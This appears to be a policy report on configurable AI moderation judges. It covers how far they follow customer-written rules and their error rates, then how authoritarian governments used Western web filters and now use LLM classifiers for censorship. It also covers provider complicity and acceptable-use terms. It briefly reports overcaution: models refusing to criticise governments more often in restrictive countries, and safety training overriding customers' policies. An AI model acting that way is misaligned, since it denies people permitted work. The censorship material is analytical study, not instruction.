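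The test conditions may also have hurt gpt-oss-safeguard's performance. The standard prompt told judges not to explain their answers, and the researchers capped each response at 512 tokens, which leaves little room for the written reasoning that OpenAI trained the model to produce.

The judges also did better on Sorry-Bench, a public collection of chatbots' replies to harmful requests. Their average balanced accuracy was 78.2 per cent under the starting policy, 80.2 under one altered policy and 73.2 under the other. The policy was altered in different ways for this dataset, so the comparison is rough, but the results still show that judges don't fail every time a customer changes the rules.

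The study is good evidence that a judge's prior can override a written policy, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens with models built for judging. The results suggest that the choice of model matters, since GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most steerable and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among the least. Steerability was not reliably connected with accuracy, so a customer who picks the judge ranked highest for accuracy may get one that is hard to steer.

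### Judges that did respond

Judges looked far more obedient in a different experiment. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested four small general-purpose models on records of AI agents at work. They wrote strict and lenient versions of one policy, both covering the same risks. The strict version used phrases such as "must not" and "any violation", while the lenient one used "should avoid" and "clear and significant violations".

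Switching from strict to lenient changed 32 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 71 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.2's, the lowest and highest shares among the four models. Across all four, 397 of the 398 changes went from unsafe to safe, as they should have. This measures only the direction of the changes, so a judge could get a perfect score even if it became more lenient about the wrong records.

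Weng and colleagues then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. They restructured sentences, swapped in synonyms, or moved the exceptions from the middle of the text to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each new version kept the same scope, exceptions, burden of proof and so on. Models sometimes give different answers to an identical prompt, so the researchers also repeated the original prompt and subtracted that random variation:

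excess changes = share of verdicts that change after rewording − share that change on repetition

GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict in 6.8 per cent of repetitions, and once the researchers subtracted this, rewording had almost no further effect on it. The other models did react to the wording. The paper's headline figure is for DeepSeek, where moving the exceptions to the front changed 9.1 per cent of verdicts beyond chance. The results table has a slightly higher figure, 10.4 per cent, for Gemini 3 Flash when the sentences were restructured.

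Someone tidying up a policy would probably regard moving the exceptions as formatting. Even adding version numbers and notes about a review committee changed between 2.5 and 10.5 per cent of verdicts, mostly towards unsafe, though some changes may have been random.

A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, did better. Rewording changed its verdicts no more often than repetition did, and it still responded strongly to the lenient policy. But 31 per cent of its verdict changes were on clear cases after a rewording that should have made no difference, and Weng and colleagues count these as unreasonable. Since repetition changed verdicts at least as often, much of this may be ordinary randomness. That is still a problem for users, but a customer could reduce it by running the judge several times.

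The experiment also suggests that judges from different providers are not interchangeable. When Weng and colleagues gave the models identical records, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 88 per cent of them but with Gemini 3 Flash on only 63 per cent. A company that switched from GPT-5.4-mini to Gemini 3 Flash could therefore change more than a third of its verdicts while keeping the same policy.

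### How both results can hold

The judges also struggled with one of Alloula and colleagues' altered policies that was simply a stricter version of the original. A willingness to adjust how strict they are, but not what they classify as harmful, therefore can't fully explain the judges' difficulty.

The distance between the new policy and the model's training probably matters more. A lenient policy that tolerates minor violations is still a fairly ordinary safety policy, but a developer may well have trained its model to treat asking where to get help with self-harm as safe, so a policy that forbids the question would contradict that training. The two experiments also used different models and material, and Weng and colleagues included many ambiguous records in their sample, for which a change of policy is more likely to change the verdict. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same judges,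 so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

A third experiment is consistent with this. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) removed the entire policy from three models' prompts, and accuracy fell by 12 to 20 percentage points because the models passed almost everything. Alloula and colleagues had seen no loss when they removed the policy. A model can often guess a conventional rule against hate speech, but it cannot guess a rule that one customer invented.

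If that is right, customers have the most control over rules on which the model has no strong prior, such as a gaming forum's ban on posts about cheating, and the least when they want to depart from common ideas about safety. This would weaken the best argument for customer-written rules, which is that some customers need a judge that will apply unusual rules about sensitive subjects. Those customers, such as a health forum for drug users or a support group for sex workers, would be the most likely to get the provider's standards instead of their own.

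### Training a judge on contradictory rules

Chakrabarti and colleagues, who developed CoPE, tried to prevent this problem during training. They began with a moderate policy in each of seven areas, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales, and wrote four variations on each, from very permissive to very strict. In some areas they also made smaller changes, such as removing one protected group from a hate-speech policy. They then labelled the same posts under the different policies.

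The resulting training set was full of contradictions, because an insult might break one policy and be acceptable under the next. A model that relied on a general sense of hate speech would keep getting answers wrong, so it had to use the text of the policy to do well. Chakrabarti and colleagues fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Google model on this data and tested it on posts and policies they had kept out of training.

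| Test | CoPE's F1 score | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, internal test | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Hate speech, public Ethos benchmark | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Toxicity | 0.90 | 0.75 | not reported |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Self-harm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Harassment | 0.73 | 0.30 | not reported |

These are good scores for a small model, and the method is a sensible answer to the problem of priors. But the biggest gains are on tests that the developers built themselves, using labels from the same kind of process that produced the training data. On Ethos, an outside benchmark, CoPE tied with GPT-4o and barely beat Llama Guard 3, which has its own fixed categories. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.83 even though it was never designed to follow a customer's policy, so doing well on Ethos probably doesn't require following that policy closely.

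The scores also apply only to clear policies in English. The method needs rules precise enough that different people reach nearly the same verdicts, and the developers left out rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended. Many real policies, including most on misinformation, contain such rules. Chakrabarti and colleagues had not tested whether the model makes more mistakes about some groups of people than others. They wrote that no well-defined measure of steerability existed, and their tables report accuracy under each policy, not how many verdicts change correctly when the policy changes.

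OpenAI's hardest test of gpt-oss-safeguard requires the model to reach the right verdict under every policy supplied. The larger model scored 46.3 per cent, the smaller model 43.6 per cent, and OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner 52.2 per cent.

Those figures sound worse than they are. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, but if there were ten and the errors were independent, a judge that was right on each one 92.6 per cent of the time would be right on all ten about 46 per cent of the time. The general-purpose model from which OpenAI made the larger judge is the more useful comparison. It scored 32.5 per cent, so training on policies helped a good deal.

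However, OpenAI ran this test on internal data and used its own reference labels as the correct answers. A high score would show that the judge interprets policies as OpenAI does. A customer with very different views on self-harm or sex would learn little from it about whether the judge can apply those views.

### What the errors look like on a million posts

A judge can follow a policy reasonably well and still flag many innocent people. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, the Bluesky study that tested Shieldstral, also gave general-purpose models the platform's detailed policy. To estimate how often ordinary posts break the rules, the researchers labelled 1,000 random posts by hand and judged 2.7 per cent to be in violation.

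Google's Gemini 3.5 did best on these posts, with a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67. In a million posts with the same mix, 27,000 would break the policy. The model would catch 67 per cent of those, or about 18,100, and miss about 8,900. Only 55 per cent of its flags would be right, so it would flag about 32,900 posts in total (18,100 / 0.55), including about 14,800 that didn't break the policy.

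The same arithmetic gives these figures for other systems in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*:

| System | Violating posts caught | Violating posts missed | Innocent posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 18,100 | 8,900 | 14,800 |
| Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model | 18,100 | 8,900 | 25,000 |
| Shieldstral | 25,900 | 1,100 | more than 300,000 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 3,200 | 23,800 | none |

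Gemini's 14,800 mistakes are only about 1.5 per cent of the innocent posts, but they nearly equal its successes because innocent posts far outnumber violating ones. The same model had a precision of 0.88 on a separate set of posts that Bluesky had already moderated, most of which broke the rules. A provider that tests its judge on a collection with a high share of violations will therefore report a higher precision than a customer will see in ordinary traffic.

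By contrast, Bluesky's own system, which combines software and human moderators, flagged very little. Its flags were all correct, but it missed 88 per cent of the violations. Gemini's extra catches may well be worth the work if a person checks every flag before anything happens to the user, but not if software closes the account straight away.

All these figures are uncertain because only about 27 of the 1,000 posts (2.7 per cent) were violations. Gemini caught roughly 18 of them, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for its recall is about 48 to 81 per cent. In a million posts with the same rate of violations, it might catch anywhere from 13,000 to 22,000. Bluesky's perfect precision is based on about three posts. The researchers also decided the correct answers themselves, rather than using the decisions of Bluesky's moderators.

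Even so, the experiment shows that customers can get better results by writing a more detailed policy. When the models had only short descriptions of each kind of violation, they flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 scores by up to 25 per cent. With little guidance, the models applied stricter standards than Bluesky's, and the added text brought them closer to the platform's.

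### Safety models that were harder to steer

Llama Guard 4, a specialised safety model, did worse on Bluesky's posts than Llama 4, the general-purpose model from which Meta made it. Using its own categories, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 0.14 on the random posts. When the researchers supplied Bluesky's policy, the score rose to 0.24, so the policy had some effect, but the score was still well below Llama 4's 0.44. Meta's safety training seems to have made the model less able to apply anyone else's rules.

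Shieldstral is the more troubling case, because Mistral AI built it to accept different policies. It flagged 34 per cent of the random posts and had an F1 score of 0.13, against 0.35 for the corresponding general-purpose Mistral model. This may be partly because the set-up used ten questions about each post, which gave a post that broke no rules ten chances to be wrongly flagged. If each question wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of posts, independently of the others, that alone would account for most of the 34 per cent. A customer could avoid many false alarms by raising the threshold, but one that entered its policy and kept the researchers' threshold of 0.5 would have flagged a third of its users' posts.

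### Political slant in the training data

Besides safety training, a prior can come from ordinary pre-training, in which case the provider may not know about it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues traced one source of such priors by comparing a large open collection of Chinese web text, of a kind developers use to train models, with articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the collection, shared long passages with those articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent.

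To test whether such text affects a model, they trained an open-weight model further on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. They also asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Assistants who compared the answers without knowing which was which judged the Chinese one more favourable to the government 75.3 per cent of the time. On questions that weren't about China, the assistants did no better than chance.

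The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within that country, commercial models' answers in that language tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free. This is a correlation, and other differences between the countries could explain some of it.

In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt gave seven models identical requests in Simplified and Traditional Chinese characters to rule out differences of translation. Mainland China mostly uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use Traditional ones. They found signs of censorship's influence in all seven models, but the evidence varied. With prompts in Chinese, GPT-4o showed this influence on all four of their measures and Llama 3.2 on only one. When the requests were about random nouns, most of the models showed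 no such difference in refusals between scripts.

Both teams studied what chatbots write, not the verdicts of AI judges, and a model that describes a president warmly might still apply a rule on insults fairly. The risk is greatest with policies that depend on what is true. If a platform bans "false claims about public institutions", its judge has to rely partly on what it has learned about those institutions. A government that floods the web with its own articles could therefore influence which posts get flagged, even if neither the customer nor the provider intended to favour it.

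### Tests of neutrality

Customers and auditors can test much of this themselves, even with a hosted judge, because they need only its verdicts, a set of real posts, and people who can label those posts under the customer's policy.

A simple first test uses posts that break exactly one rule. The tester deletes only that rule from the policy and runs the judge again. Every verdict should change to safe. When Li and colleagues tried this, the small general-purpose model Qwen3-4B changed 64 per cent of its verdicts, or 82 per cent when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to apply supplied policies, changed only 36 per cent. Li and colleagues were presenting their own competing model, but anyone can repeat the test.

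The tester should also include rules that contradict common ideas about safety, since a judge can pass an ordinary benchmark without using the policy. The support forum could check that the judge allows posts about self-harm. It could then replace "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and compare the errors. If the judge makes far fewer mistakes with the numbered labels, its prior is interfering with the policy.

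Rewording the policy or reordering its rules should not change the judge's verdicts. Li and colleagues found that shuffling the rules cut DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from about 82 to 74 per cent, while the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B held steady. Weng and colleagues treated excess changes above 5 per cent as practically significant. That limit is generous for a platform, since 5 per cent of a million posts is 50,000 verdicts that depend on how the rules were worded. A better standard is that rewording should change verdicts no more often than repeating the same prompt does.

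To test for political slant, the tester can change only the target of a post. "The governor is a liar and a coward" should get the same verdict whichever party the governor belongs to, unless the policy says otherwise. The tester could also apply Ahmed and colleagues' method by running the same post in Simplified and Traditional characters. A single difference could be an accident, so the tester needs hundreds of pairs and should look for a consistent lean.

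Measuring precision and recall requires a large random sample of ordinary traffic. If 2.7 per cent of posts break the rules, finding 400 violations means labelling nearly 15,000 posts. A recall of 67 per cent measured on those violations would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. This is a lot of labelling for a small forum, which might reasonably ask the provider or an industry body to share the cost.

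No judge can apply a policy without adding to it, because words like "rude" need interpretation. When two models disagreed about Bluesky posts, two of the researchers tried to decide which model was right and often disagreed with each other. A realistic standard would require the judge to follow the policy wherever it settles the matter, even when the rule is unusual. Where the policy leaves room for interpretation, the judge's mistakes should be no more one-sided than those of trained people working from the same text.

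A judge that meets this standard with one policy might fail with another. In Weng and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected by rewording under the first policy and the most affected under a second. The customer should therefore repeat the tests when it changes its rules substantially, adds a language or gets a new version of the model.

Passing every test isn't obviously desirable either. A perfectly neutral judge would enforce a ban on criticising the president as faithfully as a ban on film spoilers, and would approve images of child abuse if the policy allowed them. A provider may reasonably build in a few limits that no customer can remove. It should publish them, because a deliberate limit looks the same as a fault in these tests.

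## How authoritarian governments use filters and AI judges

In the 2000s, long before AI judges existed, several repressive governments enforced their bans with web filters from companies in the United States and Canada. Much as with configurable judges, the vendor supplied the engine and the customer chose what to block. The history of these filters is the best guide to what happens when a government that wants to silence its critics gets this kind of tool.

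### Web filters and their categories

The vendor of a web filter sorts millions of websites into categories such as gambling, religion and politics, and keeps the list up to date. The customer selects the categories to block and can add individual sites. When someone requests a page, the software looks up the address and either fetches the page or shows a notice.

The third-party filters that parents, schools and employers use also suit governments, because an internet provider ordered to block a large number of sites can't find them all itself. *Middle East Censors Use Western Technologies to Block Viruses and Free Speech*, from the OpenNet Initiative, an academic project that tested for censorship around the world, calls third-party filters "the only practical choice" for such providers.

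*West Censoring East* (Noman and York, 2011) found that at least nine countries in the Middle East and North Africa had used Western filters to keep more than 20 million people from social and political content. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Tunisia were among those that used SmartFilter, an American product with a database of over 25 million sites. Yemen's main internet provider, the state-run YemenNet, used Websense, another American filter. Providers in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates used Netsweeper, a Canadian filter.

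Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later searched the whole internet for Netsweeper's technical fingerprint. *Planet Netsweeper* (Dalek, Gill and colleagues, 2018) reports installations in 30 countries and examines ten closely. The filter blocked religious content in Bahrain, political campaigns in the United Arab Emirates and news sites in Yemen. By 2015 the Houthis, an armed rebel group, controlled the internet provider YemenNet and were using Netsweeper to block every web address ending in Israel's .il. Even if a vendor vets a customer carefully, someone else may be running the software a few years later.

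Governments chose which categories to block, but the vendors defined the categories and decided which sites belonged in them. Netsweeper had a category called "Alternative Lifestyles", and Dalek and colleagues concluded that a main purpose seemed to be blocking gay and transgender sites that contained no pornography, including those of HIV prevention groups. A ministry that selected this category could block hundreds of organisations without having heard of them. Netsweeper had also apparently misfiled the World Health Organization and the Christian Science Monitor under pornography, so countries that blocked pornography blocked those sites too.

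In the foreword to *West Censoring East*, Ronald Deibert, who directs Citizen Lab, and three colleagues argued that internet filters were not neutral tools, because they kept contacting their makers for new lists. They said a search company that censors results for a government can argue that access to 99 per cent of the web is worth the loss of 1 per cent, but the maker of a product that only blocks things cannot.

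The vendors' lists were weakest on local politics. They covered Arabic less thoroughly than English and often missed a country's own opposition sites, which officials then had to add by hand. An AI judge would make that part of the work much easier, since a censor could describe the opposition in a paragraph instead of listing its websites.

### How the vendors responded

Websense had a policy against government censorship, except to block child pornography or keep minors away from pornography. In 2009, after researchers reported that Yemen was using its software for censorship, the company announced that it had stopped sending database updates to the Yemeni internet providers, according to OpenNet Initiative's *Websense Bars Yemen's Government from Further Software Updates*.

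The cut-off may not have worked. In August 2010 YemenNet was blocking the OpenNet Initiative's own website, which Websense had wrongly labelled a tool for getting round filters. About ten days after the researchers confirmed the block, Websense relabelled the site as educational, and it soon became reachable from Yemen. Noman and York infer from this that Yemen was still receiving updates, though they don't claim proof. By January 2011 YemenNet had moved to Netsweeper.

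Netsweeper advertised that its product could help meet government rules based on "social, religious or political ideals". For years it didn't answer Citizen Lab's letters. In January 2016 it sued Deibert and the university for $3.5 million over a report on Yemen, then dropped the case in April. In 2018 it finally replied that it obeyed the law and "cannot prevent an end-user from manually overriding its software". Dalek and colleagues found this reply puzzling, because the governments were using the software as Netsweeper had designed it. A Canadian government export agency had guaranteed a bank's financing of the company's sale to Bahrain.

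Governments have sometimes punished the suppliers. Blue Coat, an American company, made equipment that inspects and filters internet traffic, and some of it reached Syria despite a US embargo. In 2013 the US Commerce Department fined a Dubai reseller $2.8 million for the exports. The reseller had misled Blue Coat about where the equipment was going.

Sandvine, a Canadian maker of similar equipment, faced a harsher penalty. In February 2024 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology, because Egypt had used its products to block news and target activists. Sandvine promised to leave dozens of countries with poor human rights records, and the department took it off the list that October. Citizen Lab had been publishing evidence about Sandvine since 2018, but the company seems to have changed course because the listing threatened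 its supplies.

In September 2025 journalists and human rights groups published findings from more than 100,000 leaked documents belonging to Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells national censorship systems to governments. Its clients included Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Myanmar and Pakistan. Pakistan had earlier used Sandvine's equipment.

People whose access is filtered have also found it harder to learn who made the filter. Block notices used to show the vendor's name or logo, but Noman and York found that more and more internet providers had removed this branding. An AI judge is even harder to identify, because a deleted post doesn't show which model assessed it.

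### The instructions on an unsecured server

The clearest sign of a configurable judge in state censorship is a leaked dataset. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found it on an unsecured server linked to the Chinese search company Baidu. It held about 133,000 items (300 gigabytes), according to Global Voices. China Media Project (2025), a research group that follows Chinese media, analysed a small part of it and found articles from roughly February to December 2024, each with the same instructions to a language model.

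The instructions have most of the parts of a configurable judge.

| Part of a configurable judge | What the dataset contains |
|---|---|
| Role for the model | A "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" |
| Written policy | Descriptions of 38 categories, three of them marked as highest priority |
| Content to assess | An article, from state media or from an independent account |
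| Verdict | The name of one category, in a format that other software can read |
| Penalty | None |

The three priority categories are military affairs, social developments and current political affairs. Social developments include emergencies and disputes over people's livelihoods, the kind of news that has led to public anger. One example listed under current political affairs is Taiwan's political situation. The other categories include sport and culture.

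However, the verdict only names an article's topic. China Media Project found that the military category included both a bulletin about goodwill between Indian and Chinese soldiers, which matched the official line, and a now-deleted article calling the region around North Korea a "powder keg". Because the system gives both the same label, it can't decide which to delete and can only select articles for a person or another model to examine. TechCrunch, which also reported on the dataset in March 2025, described instructions that went further, directing the model to flag political satire, including historical analogies aimed at current leaders.

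The stated aim is to filter information for "public opinion monitoring", an established industry in China. The industry grew after 2007, when parents searching for missing children exposed brick kilns that held more than 400 people in slave-like conditions. Outrage spread online faster than officials could contain it. By 2013 local governments made up 57 per cent of the industry's clients. These clients pay to learn what people are angry about, and deleting posts is only one possible response.

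Nobody has established who wrote the instructions or whether anyone used the results to censor a post. China Media Project says it could not confirm that the data came from Baidu, but it also writes in the same article that the dataset "strongly suggests" Baidu is automating its reviewers' work. The server's location is weak evidence of this, because Baidu also sells cloud services to other organisations. The labels might have been used to sort live news or to train a smaller, faster classifier.

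The dataset does show that a censor can use a general-purpose model instead of buying a specialised judge. China Media Project pasted the instructions and an article into Baidu's chatbot, which returned one of the listed categories.

### Censorship as a commercial service

Chinese law makes platforms responsible for policing their users, so every platform needs a way to moderate content. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes how Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance turned their own moderation systems into products for smaller companies. Baidu's version scores text, images, audio and video, then blocks, slows or queues each item depending on its score. Customers can build different checks for live streams and forum posts, and can run the system on their own machines.

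Chinese customers who write their own rules face a limit that Western customers don't. A Chinese gaming forum can decide how strict to be about insults, but it can't allow calls for a change of government. The state has in effect set minimum restrictions for every policy to protect itself.

Ryan and colleagues based much of their account of these products on the companies' own descriptions, which may overstate what the products can do. Their other evidence suggests that the technology has limits. They examined more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers, including some from 2025 that asked for "political acumen" and a feel for the news. The most common salary was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). Many of these reviewers also report the software's mistakes to its engineers, which helps train the software to replace them.

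Older methods are still in use. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) found over 60,000 rules for censoring search results on eight platforms available in China, including Microsoft's Bing. In February 2025, leaked work logs from the Chinese security firm TopSec revealed a tool that searched web pages for sensitive words and sent alerts, apparently for a Ministry of Public Security project (The Washington Times, 2025).

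Even Chinese chatbots rely on such methods. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a 2026 conference paper, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, Doubao and Baidu's chatbot. They wrote 80 sensitive questions with help from three experts on Chinese censorship, and put each one in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. In March 2025 they ran all 240 versions five times on each service, about 6,000 tests, and intercepted the traffic to see what the services sent to the user's browser.

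The researchers found filters outside the models that act when the user sends a question, when the service searches the web, and when the answer comes back. The services blocked questions very consistently but were less consistent with answers, sometimes sending nearly the whole answer to the user's computer before replacing it with an error message. The researchers describe the methods as traditional and dated. They argue that training a model to refuse isn't reliable enough for a company that must obey strict censorship law, so the company adds a cruder but more reliable filter.

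A platform that could lose its licence over a single phrase will keep a keyword list that catches the phrase every time, even if an AI judge can catch 95 per cent of forbidden posts. This is a reason to doubt that AI judges will replace keyword lists soon.

There is less evidence from other countries. In February 2023, an agency overseen by Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, launched Oculus, a system for finding banned material in images and video. The agency said Oculus could check 200,000 images a day. Officials described it as recognising fixed types of material, which would make it closer to a trained classifier than to a configurable judge.

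### What an AI judge changes for a censor

The saving in labour is the best-documented effect. Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI now does much of the work of online censorship in China and removes banned material within seconds. Configurable judges can also be cheap to run. CoPE, the small judge from Zentropi, takes under 200 milliseconds per item on a data-centre chip, according to Chakrabarti and colleagues, and can also run on a consumer graphics card. At 200 milliseconds each, one chip checking posts one at a time would process 432,000 a day. A censor with a modest budget could therefore check everything on a medium-sized platform, including posts nobody has reported.

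Configurable judges would probably let governments change censorship rules faster. If a fire killed workers at a factory owned by a governor's cousin, officials using a keyword filter would block the factory's name, and people would start writing "the cousin's bonfire" instead. Officials with a configurable judge could write a rule against any suggestion that the authorities had ignored warnings, and apply it that afternoon. This prediction follows from how the tool works, but no published record yet shows a government doing it.

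The experiments on steerability suggest that the judge might well apply a rule against blaming a governor for a fire. Such a rule contradicts much less of a model's safety training than the policies that models resisted, and a judge may apply it about as readily as a ban on spoilers. Nobody seems to have tested this, though the test would take few resources.

Catching irony is the most uncertain gain. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, told reporters that a language model trained on the leaked instructions would "significantly improve the efficiency and granularity" of state control. But the instructions show only that somebody wanted the model to catch satire, not that it succeeded. Advertisements from 2025 show that Chinese companies were still leaving satire and coded language to people. Models have improved since then, so the advertisements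 don't show how long this will last.

A censor can also tolerate a judge that makes many mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 posts in a million mock the president, and that a judge catches 900 of them but also flags 2 per cent of the rest, or 19,980 innocent posts. Fewer than one flag in twenty would be right. A forum that worried about losing members would not act on those flags automatically, but a platform that feared the police more than its users might delete all 20,880 posts. According to Ryan and colleagues, Chinese users have no formal way to appeal.

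Censors who use a configurable judge have to put their limits in writing. This is awkward for them because much of the power of censorship in China comes from uncertainty about where the limits are, and the limits move. A written list of exactly which jokes about the leader are forbidden can also embarrass the officials who wrote it, and the leaked dataset shows that such documents do get out.

### Whether a refusal would change anything

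If a Western company refuses a censor as a customer, the censor may use something else. Capable Chinese models, including Qwen's safety models, are free to download, and hosted ones can be very cheap. Ablove and colleagues report that, at the time of their study, a million tokens of output cost $2.19 from DeepSeek's R1 model and $60 from OpenAI's o1. China doesn't depend on Western judges, and any government with a few engineers could run a Chinese one.

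The history of web filters mostly supports this view. When Websense cut off Yemen, The Register (2009) noted that the decision left a "clear run" for SmartFilter elsewhere in the region. YemenNet replaced Websense within about two years, and Pakistan replaced Sandvine with Geedge. In Syria, internet providers censored the web with Squid, a free program for speeding up browsing, so its developers had no contract to cancel. The US National Science Foundation had helped to fund Squid.

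But a substitute can be worse or slower to arrive, which matters to the people whose speech it would restrict. OpenNet Initiative's *Internet Filtering in Yemen in 2006-2007* reports that many Yemenis in those years had an unfiltered connection whenever the number of users exceeded the limit in the provider's software licence.

Chinese models also have drawbacks for foreign governments. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from a European institute that studies Asia, found that when people asked some of these models about human rights or opposition in another country, the models often recited China's official positions instead. A judge that did this might serve a Central Asian ministry badly. Language could be another obstacle. Ryan and colleagues write that most commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan too poorly for the Chinese government's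 purposes, and that the government is paying for better ones because the market won't. A poorer state that wants to monitor a small language may not be able to afford this, so a Western model that handled the language well would be a real help.

Western models may also be politically cautious. Meta's Oversight Board found that models from four American companies were more than twice as likely to refuse requests to criticise governments in countries that restrict political speech, according to Fortune (2026). That finding is about what chatbots will write, and an AI judge might behave differently.

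There is some evidence that censors still find Western models useful. Global Voices mentions an OpenAI report that Chinese users had used OpenAI's models to monitor social media comments critical of China. They used an American product even though they had domestic alternatives, perhaps only because it was convenient.

The effect of a refusal also depends on what the provider withholds. A web filter gets worse without updates because new sites appear every day, so Websense had some power over Yemen even after the sale. An open-weight judge depends much less on updates from its maker, because the censor can add a new opposition slogan to the policy himself. A company can cut off a ministry only if it hosts the judge, because once it has published the weights, it can't stop any future customer from using them.

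One provider's refusal probably won't prevent censorship in a large or rich state. It could delay censorship in a small one, or make it more expensive and less accurate. Several providers refusing together would have a larger effect.

### Why complicity might matter anyway

Some people think this calculation misses the point. Deibert described Websense's role in Yemen as "a commercial company aiding a regime that violates human rights" in *Internet Filtering in Yemen. Yet Another Western Filtering Story*. That criticism would apply even if Yemen could have bought the same filter from another company.

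In a well-known 1973 example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, George, a chemist who needs work but opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and develop the weapons faster. If only the consequences matter, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out something important, that George himself would be making the weapons.

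Similarly, the UN Guiding Principles give companies a responsibility for harm linked to their business relationships, with no exception for harm that a competitor would have caused instead. With such an exception, every vendor in a competitive market could claim that another would have supplied the censor, and none would be responsible for doing so.

The argument has limits. A company can avoid complicity by refusing all customers in a repressive country, but the first to lose the tool may be people running an independent forum there. The provider's degree of involvement also matters. Netsweeper maintained a category that made it easy to block gay organisations, and it bid for a public contract to filter Bahrain's internet. A laboratory that publishes a general-purpose judge is closer to Squid's developers. It has no business relationship with a ministry that downloads the file, so the Guiding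 Principles apply less clearly, although it could have foreseen that some ministry would download it.

Complicity therefore seems a strong reason not to host, adapt or maintain a judge for a censor, even when the censor has alternatives. It is a weaker reason not to publish weights that chess forums and ministries can both use. The argument against publishing has to rest more on the likely consequences, which depend on how much better the new judge is than those already available.

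### Elected governments and private employers

A rule against selling to dictatorships would be fairly easy to write, but it would miss some of the abuse, because countries that hold elections, such as India, also misuse filters. Dalek and colleagues included India among their ten countries because of its long and disputed history of filtering. They found Netsweeper blocking reports from outlets such as Al Jazeera and the Telegraph about Rohingya refugees and violence against Muslims.

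Elected governments also have legitimate uses for the same software, such as blocking images of child abuse, and their courts can sometimes strike down an order that goes too far. A provider would learn more by asking what the policy prohibits, whether users can find out that it applied to them, and whether an independent court can overrule it. Even so, the answers may change after the sale. In 2011, Noman and York tested for mandatory censorship through Netsweeper at one large Indian telecoms company and found no evidence of it. In 2018, Citizen Lab's findings for India were quite different.

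Dalek and colleagues left workplaces out of their analysis because employees who can't open a site at the office can usually read it elsewhere. This was sensible for web filters, but an AI judge that reads staff messages raises a different problem. Ryan and colleagues describe a Tencent product that checks group chats, nicknames and internal announcements in workplace software for prohibited content. An employer elsewhere could tell an AI judge in one sentence to flag anyone who encourages colleagues to join a union. Many countries forbid punishing workers for organising, but a worker denied a promotion six months later would have to discover that the judge existed before challenging the decision on those grounds.

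## Whether providers' acceptable-use limits hold

Employers and ministries must accept the provider's acceptable-use policy, a contractual list of prohibited uses, before they can use most commercial AI models. Such a policy could bar an employer from searching staff messages for union organisers, or a ministry from deleting criticism of the minister. Whether it protects anyone depends on what it covers and whether the provider would learn of a breach.

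### What the terms cover

Of four large American developers, only Anthropic mentions censorship in its general terms. Its *Usage Policy* forbids customers to "Analyze or identify specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization". It also forbids them to track people without their consent through their online activities, communications or associations. A ministry that used Anthropic's model Claude to search a social network for jokes about the president would break the first rule and probably the second.

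OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect from 20 November, forbid customers to interfere with people's exercise of human rights. They do not mention censorship, but OpenAI could reasonably apply this rule to a state that deletes criticism. They also require OpenAI's approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses, though the October 2025 version did not include law enforcement. But a censor is often a telecoms regulator or a culture ministry, which could argue that the approval requirement does not cover it. OpenAI is much more specific about its commercial interests. The rule on human rights takes up half a sentence, whereas the policies list the kinds of labels, scores and corrections that customers may not use to train a competing model.

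Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which covers an open-weight model, also do not mention censorship. Google does ban tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Meta forbids users to collect or infer private information about people unless the users have a legal right to do so. This is a weak limit on governments, since they can pass a law giving themselves that right.

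The loosest terms apply to gpt-oss-safeguard, the model OpenAI built to be a judge. OpenAI's main policies cover its own services, so they do not apply to this model, which customers run on their own machines. It comes with an Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence with no list of forbidden uses, and with OpenAI's two-sentence *Usage Policy* for the gpt-oss family, which requires only that users comply with all applicable law. A platform would therefore comply with the policy if it used gpt-oss-safeguard to find insults to the president in a country whose law requires platforms to remove them.

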